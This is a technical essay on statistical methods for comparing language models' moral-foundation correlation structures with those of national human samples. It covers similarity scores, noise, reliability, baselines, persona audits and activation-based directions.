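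Fischer and Karl (2019), in *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*, give the usual cut-offs for φ as .85 for fair similarity and .95 for equality. They also show that these cut-offs are lenient. For a workplace questionnaire in New Zealand and Brazil, φ was .97 and .98 on the two dimensions, but ordinary correlations between the same loadings were only .81 and .89.

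Using several dimensions raises another problem, because the axes are arbitrary. Two groups can have the same structure and still show different loadings, just as two maps of one town can have north at different angles. Procrustes analysis therefore turns one set of loadings to fit the other before comparing them. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, use this version:

$$R^{*}=\arg\min_{R^{\top}R=I}\lVert HR-M\rVert_F \qquad P=\operatorname{corr}\big(\operatorname{vec}(HR^{*}),\operatorname{vec}(M)\big)$$

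$H$ and $M$ hold the human and model loadings, with one row per item. The first formula finds the rotation or reflection $R^{*}$ that minimizes the total squared difference between the two sets of loadings, and the second correlates all the loadings after applying it. With two dimensions, the example gives .97 for A and .96 for B. Because $R^{*}$ is chosen to improve the fit, some similarity is guaranteed. The score also leaves out any information in the smaller dimensions that were dropped.

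| Score | Model and A | Model and B | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern score | .99 | .50 | Level and spread |
| Root-mean-square difference (lower is closer) | .31 | .22 | Nothing, but it mixes level, spread and pattern |
| Tucker's φ, first dimension | 1.00 | 1.00 | Size of loadings, all other dimensions |
| Procrustes similarity, two dimensions | .97 | .96 | Orientation of axes, smaller dimensions |

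The pattern score and the root-mean-square difference are the better pair for moral correlations, because together they separate the two questions and neither requires a choice of dimensions. The choice of score can change which model ranks closest to people. In Zheng and colleagues' sorting study, the model with the highest Procrustes similarity to people did not have the highest similarity on a table of distances.

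### How much of a score is noise

A correlation $r$ from $n$ people has a standard error of about

$$\text{SE}\approx\frac{1-r^2}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

With 205 people, the size of the national samples in Atari and colleagues, and a correlation near .3, the standard error is .91/14.3, or about .06. Two samples of that size from the same nation would typically differ by .09 on any one correlation. For the correlation between equality and proportionality, two different nations typically differ by about .18. So chance alone produces differences about half as large as those researchers hope to detect.

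Noise also lowers the pattern score. If the true correlations within a nation have variance $V$ across the pairs, two samples from that nation should score roughly

$$\frac{V}{V+\text{SE}^2}$$

The expected pattern score for two samples from one nation is .85 if the true correlations have a standard deviation of .15, and .71 if it is .10. Suppose a neighbouring nation's true pattern correlates at .90 with the first nation's. With the standard deviation at .15, samples from the two nations should score about .90 × .85 = .76. That is hard to distinguish from .85, because six foundations give only 15 pairs. Even if those pairs were independent, an observed score of .80 would have a 95% confidence interval from .49 to .93. Many national tables therefore can't be told apart at this sample size.

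The pairs aren't independent, either. Each foundation appears in five of the 15, so a few unusual answers about purity shift five correlations together. Diedrichsen and colleagues show what shared noise can do. They simulated pure noise, with a slight correlation of .15 between the noise in neighbouring conditions, and asked which of two structures it resembled. The correlation score chose the same structure in about 77% of the simulations, though neither was present. In a survey, questions that stand next to each other could have a similar effect. One remedy is whitening, which gives less weight to differences that noise tends to produce. If $V_e$ is the covariance matrix of the errors, the whitened score is

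$$\frac{a^{\top}V_e^{-1}m}{\sqrt{(a^{\top}V_e^{-1}a)(m^{\top}V_e^{-1}m)}}$$

This version keeps level as well as pattern, because it doesn't subtract the averages.

A further source of error is the choice of statements. A claim that a model resembles Peruvians should also hold for other statements about the same wrongs. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, tested what happens when researchers allow for chance in who took part but not in which items they saw. The rate of false positives grew with the number of participants and reached 60% at 40 participants, against an intended 5%. Their remedy is to resample both people and items with replacement and recompute the score each time. Simply doing both at once counts the measurement noise three times, so they combine the variances from three separate resamplings:

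$$\hat\sigma^2=2\,(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{people}}+\hat\sigma^2_{\text{items}})-\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$$

In their simulations, the estimates were accurate with at least 20 participants and 40 items. Six foundations are far too few items, but the questionnaire's 36 statements, which form 630 pairs, come close to 40.

### Unreliable scales and narrow ranges

Even with unlimited respondents, a noisy scale gives correlations that are too low. If $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of two scales (the share of each scale's variance that isn't noise), then

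$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

Attenuation, the lowering of correlations by unreliable measurement, affects their pattern as well as their level, because one unreliable scale lowers every correlation that involves it. Suppose that four kinds of wrong all truly correlate at .50, that three of the scales are perfectly reliable, and that the impurity scale has a reliability of .49. The three correlations with impurity drop to .35 and the others stay at .50. Impurity then looks like a separate part of morality only because its questions measure it unreliably.

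This is a real risk with the older foundations questionnaire. Atari and colleagues report that the reliability of its scales is often below .70, the conventional minimum, and is especially low for care and fairness in most less WEIRD populations. Weak correlations between care and the binding foundations in such a population may therefore come from the questionnaire. Dividing by the square root in the formula corrects for this, but the correction depends on accurate estimates of reliability, and the corrected correlation can exceed 1 when those estimates are too low.

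A narrow range of respondents also lowers correlations. If a sample's standard deviation on one judgment is only a fraction $u$ of the full population's, because the survey reached mainly devout people, for instance, the correlation becomes

$$r'=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

Language models tend to give answers with a narrow spread. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, an audit of 37 models that answered in the role of employees described to them, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) found about half the human spread together with correlations that were too high. They attribute the high correlations to the narrow spread, but that can't be the whole explanation, because moving every answer halfway to the midpoint halves the spread without changing any correlation. More likely, the models' answers also lack much of the inconsistency that people show from one question to the next. The range-restriction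 formula, by which a correlation of .50 falls to .28 when the spread is halved, assumes that this inconsistency remains, so it shouldn't be used to "correct" a model's correlations.

### Ceilings, chance levels and baselines

A pattern score of .76 could be excellent or poor, depending on how high two groups of people from the same nation would score against each other. To measure this, a researcher can randomly split a nation's respondents into halves, compute a table of correlations from each half, and score one table against the other. The average score over many such splits is a human-to-human ceiling. *Geometric Stability* (2026) notes that such a ceiling needs several estimates of the same structure, typically one per person in brain research. In a survey, each person supplies only one data point for each correlation, so the estimates have to come from groups.

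Halves are noisier than the full sample, and the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts for that:

$$r_{\text{full}}=\frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1+r_{\text{half}}}$$

A score of .73 between halves corresponds to .85 between two full samples. A model whose correlations contained no sampling noise could score up to .92, the square root of .85. The ceiling therefore depends on the sizes of both samples. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's data on 263 Lithuanian employees, 53 held-out people reached a pattern score of .76, while 100 employees scored .92 against all 263. The second group was larger, but it was also compared partly with itself, since its members were among the 263. A ceiling should be calculated from people who aren't in the reference sample.

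At the other end of the scale is the score that chance would give. A permutation null shuffles the names of the categories in one table, moving rows and columns together, and recomputes the score many times. If $N$ is the number of shuffles, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffled scores}\ge\text{observed score}\}}{N+1}$$

With few categories, one can try every order. The four in the example have 24 orders, and 8 of them leave the model's table unchanged because its two close pairs stay together. The model's .99 with population A therefore has a p-value of 8/24, or .33. Six foundations have 720 orders. Suppose a model shows the American grouping in its simplest form, with care and equality in one group, the other four foundations in the second, equal correlations within groups and lower ones between them. Then 48 orders leave its table unchanged, so p can't be below 48/720, or .067,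 and even a perfect match would not be significant at the usual 5% level. Reaching significance would require finer differences among the correlations or an analysis of separate statements.

The null matters even more for Tucker's φ. On a work engagement questionnaire, the 37 models averaged .86, just above the usual cut-off, but shuffling the questions still gave .76 on average.

Trying many populations and reporting the best match inflates the score further. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give a bound on the expected best of $C$ chance scores with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$:

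$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best}]\le \mu+c\,\sigma\sqrt{\log C}$$

where $c$ is a constant. If 19 nations had unrelated tables with 15 independent pairs each, the best chance match would average about .49. Real nations resemble each other, so the inflation is smaller, but its size is hard to guess. Gröger and colleagues' solution is to shuffle, take the best match again, and compare the observed best with those. They applied this to claims that neural networks grow more alike as they get larger. Most of the apparent trend disappeared for measures of overall similarity, though agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

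Scoring higher than a shuffle shows only that the two tables have something in common, which may be the wording of the questions. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) finds that in established questionnaires, questions about the same trait are worded more alike than questions about different traits.

The baseline for a model should therefore be a third table, built from the wording alone. A researcher turns each statement into an embedding, averages the similarities for each pair of foundations, and scores this table against the human one. The partial correlation from the previous section shows how much the model resembles people beyond what wording accounts for. If the model and the people have a pattern score of .80, and the wording table scores .75 with each of them, the partial correlation is (.80 − .5625)/(1 − .5625), or .54. This probably removes too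 much, because people have moral reasons for thinking that some wrongs are close in meaning. For a claim about one country, it is better to remove the average human table, which contains whatever all the nations share, including the effect of wording.

### Testing the score on people first

Before using a score to say which country a model resembles, a researcher should test the score on people whose country is known. The researcher can hold out half of each national sample, compute its correlations, and see which country's remaining half they match best. With 19 nations, guessing would be right about 5% of the time. If held-out Egyptians match Kenya or Argentina as often as Egypt, then a model's best match with Egypt is not evidence that it resembles Egyptians. If the wrongly matched countries are almost always from the same region, the score can still support a claim about regions.

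Schütt and colleagues checked their own method in a similar way. They simulated brain data from one layer of an image-recognition network and tested whether the analysis would identify that layer. A wrong layer came out significantly ahead of the right one in only about 1.5% of cases. The same check can be used for nations, but the 1.5% figure doesn't carry over to them, because nations may well differ less from one another than those layers did.

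A harder test is possible with existing data on values. *Structural equivalence of the values domain across cultures* (2008) compares answers to Schwartz's survey from 38 countries, each with one sample of students and one of teachers. If a score matched teachers with students from their own country, it would reflect a national pattern rather than a peculiarity of one sample. Sampling error explained some, but not all, of the differences from the average structure, which suggests that there are real differences to detect. Western samples were closer to the average than non-Western ones, and the contrast between "protection" and "growth" values was greater in more developed societies.

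### When people and models answer differently

A high score could pass all these checks and still compare two different things. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers must establish measurement invariance between people and language models before interpreting a human test given to a model. In its strict form, the condition is

$$F(X\mid \xi=y,\,g)=F(X\mid \xi=y)$$

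where $X$ is the answers, $\xi$ is the trait, such as concern for purity, $F$ is the distribution of the answers, and $g$ is the group. In words, a person and a model with the same concern for purity should be equally likely to give each answer. As between nations, comparing correlations requires equal loadings but not equal intercepts. This isn't circular. Invariance is about how statements relate to their foundations, while the scores above can compare how the foundations relate to each other.

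There is evidence that the condition can fail badly. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires containing reverse-worded scales. People who agree with the ordinary statements tend to disagree with the reversed ones, so the two correlated at −.69 to −.82 in people, but at +.61 to +.81 in the models. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variance in the models' answers and 9–16% in people's. If a model answered the foundations questionnaire with that much bias, two unrelated foundations would correlate at about .85, by the formula for answering style in the previous section. Without reversed statements, a researcher might mistake the model's tendency to agree for the single moral dimension found in most of the 19 nations.

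High reliability doesn't rule this out. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a test by Dorner and colleagues in which three models took a personality inventory. The models' answers were often internally consistent but didn't form the five groups that people's answers form. A habit of agreeing makes answers consistent, which raises the usual reliability figure.

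But not all models fail this way. All 31 models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked gave opposite answers to ordinary and reversed statements, as people do. Those models were playing individual employees, which may be why the results differ from Meyer and colleagues'. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people with models that imitated them on a personality inventory. When the models received only demographic information, two of the four grouped the questions as people did, and the other two did so only after the researchers removed some questions. Grouping the questions as people do is only the weakest form of invariance. Invariance therefore has to be tested for each model and each way of prompting it.

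Fischer and Karl say that comparing two groups' means or correlations is invalid if the groups don't share a factor structure. *GYROval* reports that cross-cultural researchers disagree about how much a failed invariance test should count: some consider strict invariance too demanding, and Meuleman and colleagues reply that violating it distorts conclusions.

Researchers can also study structure without claiming that models have the human trait. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and examined which dimensions distinguish the models from each other. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models, which is true of their answers whether or not the component corresponds to anything in human psychology. Primatologists likewise use Procrustes rotation and Tucker's φ to compare the structure of personality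 ratings between groups of chimpanzees, as *On Great Ape Personality Structure* describes, though those groups belong to the same species.

The descriptive view seems right, within limits. A researcher can say that the pattern in a model's answers to 36 statements is closer to the American pattern than to the Egyptian one without assuming that the model has a concern for purity. To support this claim, the researcher still needs a ceiling, a null and a wording baseline, but not invariance. The claim wouldn't justify predicting how the model will judge an impure act that isn't in the questionnaire, or which of its other judgments will change if a developer trains it to be more lenient about impurity.

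## Measuring a model's moral correlations from its answers

Most studies get varied answers by questioning many models, questioning one model repeatedly, or having one model role-play many people. Only role-playing is meant to reproduce a correlation across people.

### Many models, one answer each

Kirgis's comparison of model providers is the clearest example of correlating moral ratings across models. The models rated each vignette from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong) in a separate request, so that no rating could affect another. The binding foundations correlated with each other, as moral foundations theory predicts, but care correlated with sanctity and authority instead of fairness.

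Kirgis's explanation, that every company wants to avoid toxic output, can't be right as it stands, because the correlations wouldn't change if every company made its models stricter about care by the same amount. It could be right only if companies differ in how strongly they suppress toxicity, and if that suppression affects care, sanctity and authority together but not fairness.

The vignettes partly support the amended version. In one care vignette, a boy chuckles at an amputee, and in one sanctity vignette, a man has sex with a frozen chicken. Training against toxic output could plausibly affect judgments of both, and would have little to do with judgments of a student copying exam answers. But a typical authority vignette, in which a girl takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders, isn't toxic. The averages don't fit well either. The models rate care violations more severely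 than Americans do, but sanctity and authority violations less severely, so something else would have to be lowering the sanctity and authority ratings.

General strictness could also link care with authority. The survey includes breaches of mere convention, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone. Models from xAI and Meta rate these at least as severely as people do, while the other companies' models rate them close to 0. A model that rates these breaches severely probably rates disobedience and mockery more severely too. But strictness should also link care with fairness, so it isn't a full explanation.

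Existing data could help decide between these explanations. A researcher could score each vignette for toxicity and check whether the correlation between care and sanctity depends on the toxic ones, or control for each model's ratings of the convention vignettes. Comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions would show whether companies' later training creates the correlation. Kirgis acknowledges that the study can't identify causes or determine whether the differences come from pre-training or later training.

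The sample is also small. If the 21 models were independent, an observed correlation of .6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about .2 to .8. Models from the same company cluster together, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. The difference between care's weak correlation with fairness and its strong correlation with sanctity may therefore disappear in a larger sample.

### One model, many runs

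Zheng and colleagues studied individual models by running each one repeatedly. They used Q methodology, in which people sort statements by priority instead of rating them one at a time. Participants sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, each with a fixed number of places, from 8 in each end column to 28 in the middle. Because nobody can put everything in the top column, a habit of agreeing can't affect the result. The 35 participants lived in 22 countries and had 17 native languages. Twelve models ranked the same statements, and a fixed rule divided each ranking into columns of the same sizes as the participants'. Each model ran ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at 0.7, giving 240 model sorts.

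The researchers correlated the human participants with one another and found three shared viewpoints, which they named Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5). Each viewpoint is an idealized sort of the statements, so every statement has three human coordinates, one for its place in each viewpoint. The three model coordinates come from principal component analysis of ten runs, which finds the main ways a model's runs differ.

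The researchers then compared the two sets of coordinates, using the Procrustes similarity from the previous section and a rank correlation between the distances separating the statements. These are the results at temperature 0, with the least repeatable models first:

| Model | Agreement between runs | Procrustes similarity | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | .473 | .372 | .105 |
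| GPT-3.5-Turbo | .546 | .277 | .032 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | .599 | .371 | .176 |
| GPT-5.2 | .728 | .186 | .029 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | .759 | .047 | −.012 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | .794 | .174 | .052 |
| Qwen3-Max | .803 | .237 | .122 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | .863 | .139 | −.040 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | .997 | .065 | −.033 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 1.000 | undefined | undefined |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | undefined | undefined |
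| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | undefined | undefined |

Even the best scores, .372 and .176, are low. Because the rotation is fitted, two unrelated structures with 140 statements and three equally weighted dimensions would still score about .12. The bottom three models repeated their answers so exactly that no structure could be computed from their runs. At temperature 0.7, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview's answers varied enough to compute a score, but those of the two Qwen models still did not.

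Worryingly, the models in the table that looked most human tended to be the least consistent between runs. Agreement between runs and Procrustes similarity correlate at −.82 across the nine models with a score, and again at −.82 across the ten models with a score at temperature 0.7. Gemini-2.5-Pro produced nearly the same ranking every time, which suggests very definite priorities, but its Procrustes similarity was .065.

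This probably happens because the human coordinates show what people with each viewpoint prioritize, while the model coordinates show only what changes from run to run. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average sort, which removes a model's settled priorities from the comparison. Zheng and colleagues also compared each model's average sort directly with the three human viewpoints, which seems more relevant to what a reader would want to know. The best correlations had a median of .143 and a maximum of .332, so the models' priorities didn't closely resemble the human viewpoints by this measure either.

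The priorities also changed when the researchers reworded the instructions. At temperature 0, GPT-5.1's average sorts under two wordings, each from three runs, correlated at .099. Given how well single runs agree, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a correlation of about .73 if rewording makes no difference. The wording therefore mattered much more than the random variation that the main analysis depends on.

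Differences between runs of a model aren't comparable with differences between people. Two people who differ over both obedience and tradition usually differ in upbringing or outlook, and nothing like that changes between runs. The runs could still show which statements the model treats as related, since a model that happens to rank one statement about tradition early may then rank similar ones early too. But they wouldn't show which population the model resembles.

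Asking each question in a separate conversation removes even this kind of link. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, gave the older moral foundations questionnaire to six open models in this way. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of drawing answers at random. When they tried to simulate full questionnaires from these probabilities, the covariances between questions fell towards zero, as expected from the argument in the first section.

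In Andersen and Dichas's sample of 1,282 Norwegians, care and fairness correlate at .61, and loyalty, authority and purity correlate with one another at .64 to .67. Correlations between the two sets of foundations are only .08 to .37. Norway thus shows the same division as the United States on the older questionnaire, although Belgium, France and Switzerland did not show it on the newer one. Andersen and Dichas could compare the models with Norwegians only on average scores. Telling the models to answer as a typical Norwegian respondent brought three of them 44–77% closer to the Norwegian averages, but the models' correlations remain unknown.

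### One model in many roles

Asking a model to answer as assigned personas comes closest to a human survey, especially if the personas describe real survey respondents. The researcher can then also compare each of the model's answers with the one the respondent gave.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did this with the 263 Lithuanian employees in their survey, who had answered 68 questions about organizational change, engagement with their work, and performance. They gave 37 models the profiles of the same 100 employees, with details such as age, position and sector. Each model answered the whole questionnaire in one go for each employee. A combined score from 0 to 1 compares the artificial sample with the real one on answer frequencies, correlations and three other properties.

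The best model scored .81, a Gaussian copula scored .82, and the real answers of the same 100 people scored .89. A copula is a statistical method that generates artificial respondents with the answer frequencies and correlations of a real sample, here the other 163 employees, without using the meaning of the questions. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, which never saw anyone's answers, but it shows that a high score proves little. A simple classifier could tell every model's respondents from real ones almost perfectly, but it couldn't do this for the copula's.

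### Correlations that are too strong

A follow-up audit by the same authors, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), gives the clearest figures on how far the models' correlations exceed the human ones. It tested 47 ordinary text-generating models and 14 decision models, a new kind that returns a probability for each point of the answer scale instead of text. The table uses medians for the models. Its last column shows how much more strongly questions correlate within a subscale, such as vigour at work, than between subscales.

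| Source of answers | Average correlation between questions | Share of variance on the largest dimension | Within subscales minus between |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 263 employees | .22 | 28% | .16 |
| The 100 employees whose profiles the models received | .25 | 33% | .15 |
| Text-generating models | .36 | 49% | .17 |
| Decision models | .28 | 37% | .11 |

The decision models' answers correlate with each other about as strongly as people's do, but probably only because they are rounded to whole numbers. Each answer starts as an average of the scale points, weighted by probability. Before rounding, a single dimension accounts for 52–85% of the variance, so a persona's answers to nearly all the questions rise or fall together. Rounding weakens these correlations, but the subscales remain less distinct than in people.

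How a researcher reads an answer from a model's probabilities matters as much as the choice of model. For a decision model called Jev 1.13, the pattern score against the human correlations is .66 with rounded averages and .67 with the most likely answers. It drops to .35 if the researcher draws each answer at random from the same probabilities, because independent draws add noise that the questions don't share. Random drawing also makes the answer frequencies much closer to human ones. A researcher who chooses a method after seeing the results can therefore choose whether the correlations or the answer frequencies look more human.

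The problem persists in newer models. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared successive releases in ten product lines, including models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In eight lines, the newest release did worse than its predecessor on the combined score. The drop exceeded sampling noise in five of them, and no line improved by more than noise.

*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) describes two other studies that found distorted correlations. In Barrie and Cerina's work, personas distort the correlations within belief systems even when the answers to each question look acceptable. In a study by Choi and colleagues, simulated respondents inflate the correlation between believing misinformation and intending to share it. The paper recommends counting a correlation structure cleaner than the human one as a failure.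 This seems right, because real respondents are inconsistent, and answers without that inconsistency don't come from a process like theirs.

### Where the extra correlation comes from

A persona describes only a small part of a person, and most of what makes people's answers correlate lies outside it. Suppose a profile explains a share $R^2$ of the variance in the answers to each of two questions. Write $\rho_p$ for the correlation between the parts that the profile predicts, and $\rho_e$ for the correlation between the parts it doesn't. Then the answers correlate at

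$$r=R^2\rho_p+(1-R^2)\,\rho_e$$

If $\rho_p$ = .6, $\rho_e$ = .3 and the profile explains 20% of the variation in people's answers, then $r$ = .2 × .6 + .8 × .3 = .36. When a model answers the two questions in separate conversations, the remaining variation in its answers is independent, so $\rho_e$ is about 0. If the model's answers depend on the profile as much as people's do, $r$ is only .12. If they depend on it three times as much, $r$ = .6 × .6 = .36, which matches the correlation in people, but almost all of the model's correlation comes from the profile, compared with a third of people's. If the model's answers depend on the profile even more, its correlation is stronger than people's.

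Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 attributes, including the respondent's ratings of 21 personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions for each persona, one question per conversation. These attributes explained 19% of the variance in people's answers, but 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's.

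Repeating the questions didn't restore the missing individual variation. When Suchecki and Florès ran 1,000 of the personas three times, the variation between GPT-5-mini's runs was only 12% as large as the variation in people's answers that their profiles don't explain.

They also report how many dimensions the answers effectively have: 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. This number, the participation ratio, depends only on the size of the correlations. For $p$ questions with an average squared correlation $\overline{r^2}$, it is

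$$\text{PR}=\frac{p}{1+(p-1)\,\overline{r^2}}$$

The typical correlation (the square root of $\overline{r^2}$) is then about .20 for people, .38 for Gemini and .36 for GPT-5-mini. So the models' correlations are almost twice as strong as people's in this survey too, although it covers different countries and topics and asks the questions separately.

Two of the 15 questions are close to moral foundations, and the models overused the profile on both. One asks whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn. The profile accounts for 23% of the variance in people's answers. In each model's answers, it produces 122% as much variance as people's answers show in total, from all their differences combined. The other question asks whether the country most needs loyalty towards its leaders. The profile accounts for 16% of the variance in people's answers,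 and it produces variance equal to 72% of the human total in Gemini's answers and 83% in GPT-5-mini's.

The models' answers also depend on different parts of the profile than people's do. On reducing income differences, the best predictor of people's answers is their country. For GPT-5-mini, the persona's rating of equal treatment accounts for 67% of the predictable variation, compared with 14% in people. Suchecki and Florès call this semantic anchoring, because the model gives most weight to the attribute closest in meaning to the question. On loyalty to leaders, GPT-5-mini relies mainly on the persona's ratings of following rules and of a strong government. If it relies on the same two ratings for another moral question, its answers to that question will correlate with its answers on loyalty, whether or not people's do.

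When a model answers the whole questionnaire in one conversation, its earlier answers can add to the correlation. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė hypothesize that a model may reduce a detailed persona to one trait, such as being hardworking, and may reuse an answer for later questions with similar wording. They tried splitting the questionnaire into 12 separate requests but didn't compute the factor structure of those answers, which would be an easy test.

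Training on complete human questionnaires can correct a model's correlations. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) used the same survey's 21 value questions. A model fine-tuned on single questions matched the answer frequencies well, but in countries outside the training data, its error averaged .49 on Cronbach's alpha, a reliability measure that rises with the correlations between questions. Combining it with a second model, trained on complete questionnaires with earlier answers visible, reduced the error to .03. The combined model is useful for simulating surveys, but it can't show which moral links an ordinary model has picked up, because the researchers trained it on the human ones.

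### What a comparison of wording can reproduce

Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, tested how well similarity of wording alone can predict survey answers, using one survey on automated vehicles and another on light electric vehicles. Three language models received 20%, 50% or 80% of a person's answers and filled in the rest. As a baseline, a simple program turned every possible answer into a sentence, such as one agreeing with a statement, and chose the sentence whose embedding was closest to that of one of the person's known answers.

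With 20% of the answers known, the language models reproduced the human covariances for automated vehicles better than the baselines did. Their RV coefficients, where 1 means that two covariance tables have the same shape, were .91 to .94, compared with .71 to .74 for the baselines. For light electric vehicles, the baselines did better, with .91 to .95 compared with .87 to .91 for the language models. All the scores rose to nearly 1 when 80% of the answers were known, but most of the answers in the data were then real.

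Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl suggest that the automated-vehicle survey was easier because its data are public and its topic is widely studied, so the models' training data may have included the answers or similar ones. Without familiar material, the models may rely on similarity of meaning. The study used only two surveys, so other differences between them could also explain the reversal. A high RV coefficient didn't guarantee a human-like structure. The researchers could never fit the established factors to the baselines' answers, even where the baselines had the best covariances.

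Familiar material is a bigger concern for moral surveys because the foundations questionnaires are public, and hundreds of papers explain which statements belong together and how liberals and conservatives answer them. A model could reproduce the two groups of foundations from its knowledge of the theory. New statements and unpublished human answers would provide better evidence.

### How far these results apply to morality

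The audits mostly concern work, vehicles and general social attitudes, so their exact figures shouldn't be applied to judgments of cruelty or disloyalty. But the formula for personas doesn't depend on the topic, so a model that relies too heavily on profiles will produce distorted correlations in a moral survey too. The obedience and loyalty questions suggest the distortion may be larger there. Companies train models much more deliberately on moral topics than on attitudes to vehicles. If this training makes a model condemn cruelty equally harshly in every role, the correlations between care and everything else could be too weak instead of too strong.

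Data for a direct test of a model's moral correlations already exist. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa and colleagues, 2025) gave the 30 questions of the older moral foundations questionnaire to models playing many personas. The study measured how stable a model's ratings are and how much they change with the persona. It published the rating for every persona, model and question, so anyone can compute the correlations between foundations. Because the personas don't correspond to a survey sample, these correlations would show how the model portrays differences between people and couldn't be compared directly with a nation's.

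The most likely error in judging whose morality a model resembles is an exaggerated general factor. A role-playing model whose answers all rise and fall together would look less American, and perhaps more like Egyptians or Nigerians, whose moral foundations form a single group, even if it had learned nothing about either population. Independent draws instead pull all correlations towards zero, which could make a model look like Belgians, whose ratings of equality and proportionality are practically unrelated.

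### Designing a test that could fail

A careful tester would build the personas from respondents to the human survey. The profiles should leave out personal values that restate the moral questions, or a second run should remove them. Suchecki and Florès ran such a test with GPT-5-mini and found that withholding the three most influential attributes for each question cut the variation explained by the persona by about half. Correlations that remain after this removal are less likely to come from a profile line that paraphrases the question.

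The tester should also check how much of each correlation comes from the model staying consistent with its earlier answers in a conversation. One way is to give every persona the full questionnaire twice, in separate conversations and in a different order each time. Correlating answers about cheating and impurity within the same run gives the usual figure. Correlating cheating from one run with impurity from the other removes the effect of earlier answers. If the second correlation is much lower, consistency within a conversation produced part of the first.

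Before computing correlations, researchers need to check that a model's answers depend on the content of the questions. Andersen and Dichas used two control questions with obvious answers, which 92% of their Norwegian respondents passed. Only three of six models passed. The other three still had average scores close to the human ones, because their answers stayed near the middle of the scale, where the human averages also happened to be. Reversing the answer scale, so that 1 meant the strongest agreement, cut Qwen3-8B's chance of passing from 99% to about 30%, which suggests that it had been choosing answers by the position of the number on the scale.

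Reverse-worded statements are another check. In the audit of decision models, people disagreed with the statement "I usually resist new ideas", averaging 1.86 out of 5, while one model averaged 3.86. That model answered most negated statements as if they were positive. Researchers can catch such an error, or a mistake in their own scoring, by checking a single statement with a predictable answer.

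For comparison, the tester needs a second human sample as large as the artificial one. When compared with the 100 employees alone, another 100 real employees reached .79 on the combined score, and the best model reached .84. Since a model can outscore real people, the score can't rank good simulations at this sample size. A copula and a regression on the profile are also worth including as baselines, because a language model that doesn't beat them has added nothing measurable.

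Some results should make a researcher suspect that a structure is false:

| Warning sign | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger correlations than in people, mostly on one dimension | Heavy reliance on a few persona details, or a habit of agreeing | Remove those details; add reverse-worded statements |
| Human-looking averages with little variation | Flat answers near the middle of the scale | Control questions; reversed answer scale |
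| Foundations that split exactly as the theory says | Knowledge of the published questionnaire | New statements with unpublished human answers |
| Correlations that change with the way of reading the answers | Rounding, or noise from independent draws | Fix the method in advance and report the alternatives |
| Higher resemblance for less repeatable models | Coordinates based on run-to-run noise | Compare the models' average priorities directly |
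| A different structure after rewording the instructions | Dependence on the prompt | Several wordings, with results for each |

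## Measuring moral correlations inside the network

A model's answers depend on the wording of the request, the persona and the way a researcher reads the answer scale. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by examining activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each word. They can check whether cruelty, cheating and disloyalty have separate directions in the activations, and how closely those directions are related. This requires access to the network's internals, so the evidence comes from models that anyone can download, most smaller and older than the leading commercial ones.

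### Extracting a direction

The simplest method is the difference of means: the average activations for texts about cheating, for example, minus the average for a contrast set of other texts, at one layer of the network. Each text needs a single list of numbers, so the researcher either keeps the activations at the last token or averages over all tokens. If $x_t$ is the list for text $t$, $A$ is the set of texts about cheating and $B$ is the contrast set, the direction is

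$$d=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}x_t-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t\in B}x_t \qquad \hat d=\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

The second step divides $d$ by its own length, so that only the direction remains.

The contrast set affects the result as much as the texts about cheating do. Suppose activations consist of three numbers, and the first marks moral content of any kind. The activations average (1, 1, 0) for texts about cruelty, (1, 0, 1) for texts about cheating and (0, 0, 0) for neutral texts. Subtracting the neutral average gives the directions (1, 1, 0) for cruelty and (1, 0, 1) for cheating, which share their first number. Subtracting the cheating and cruelty averages from each other instead gives (0, 1, −1) for cruelty and (0, −1, 1) for cheating, which are exact opposites.

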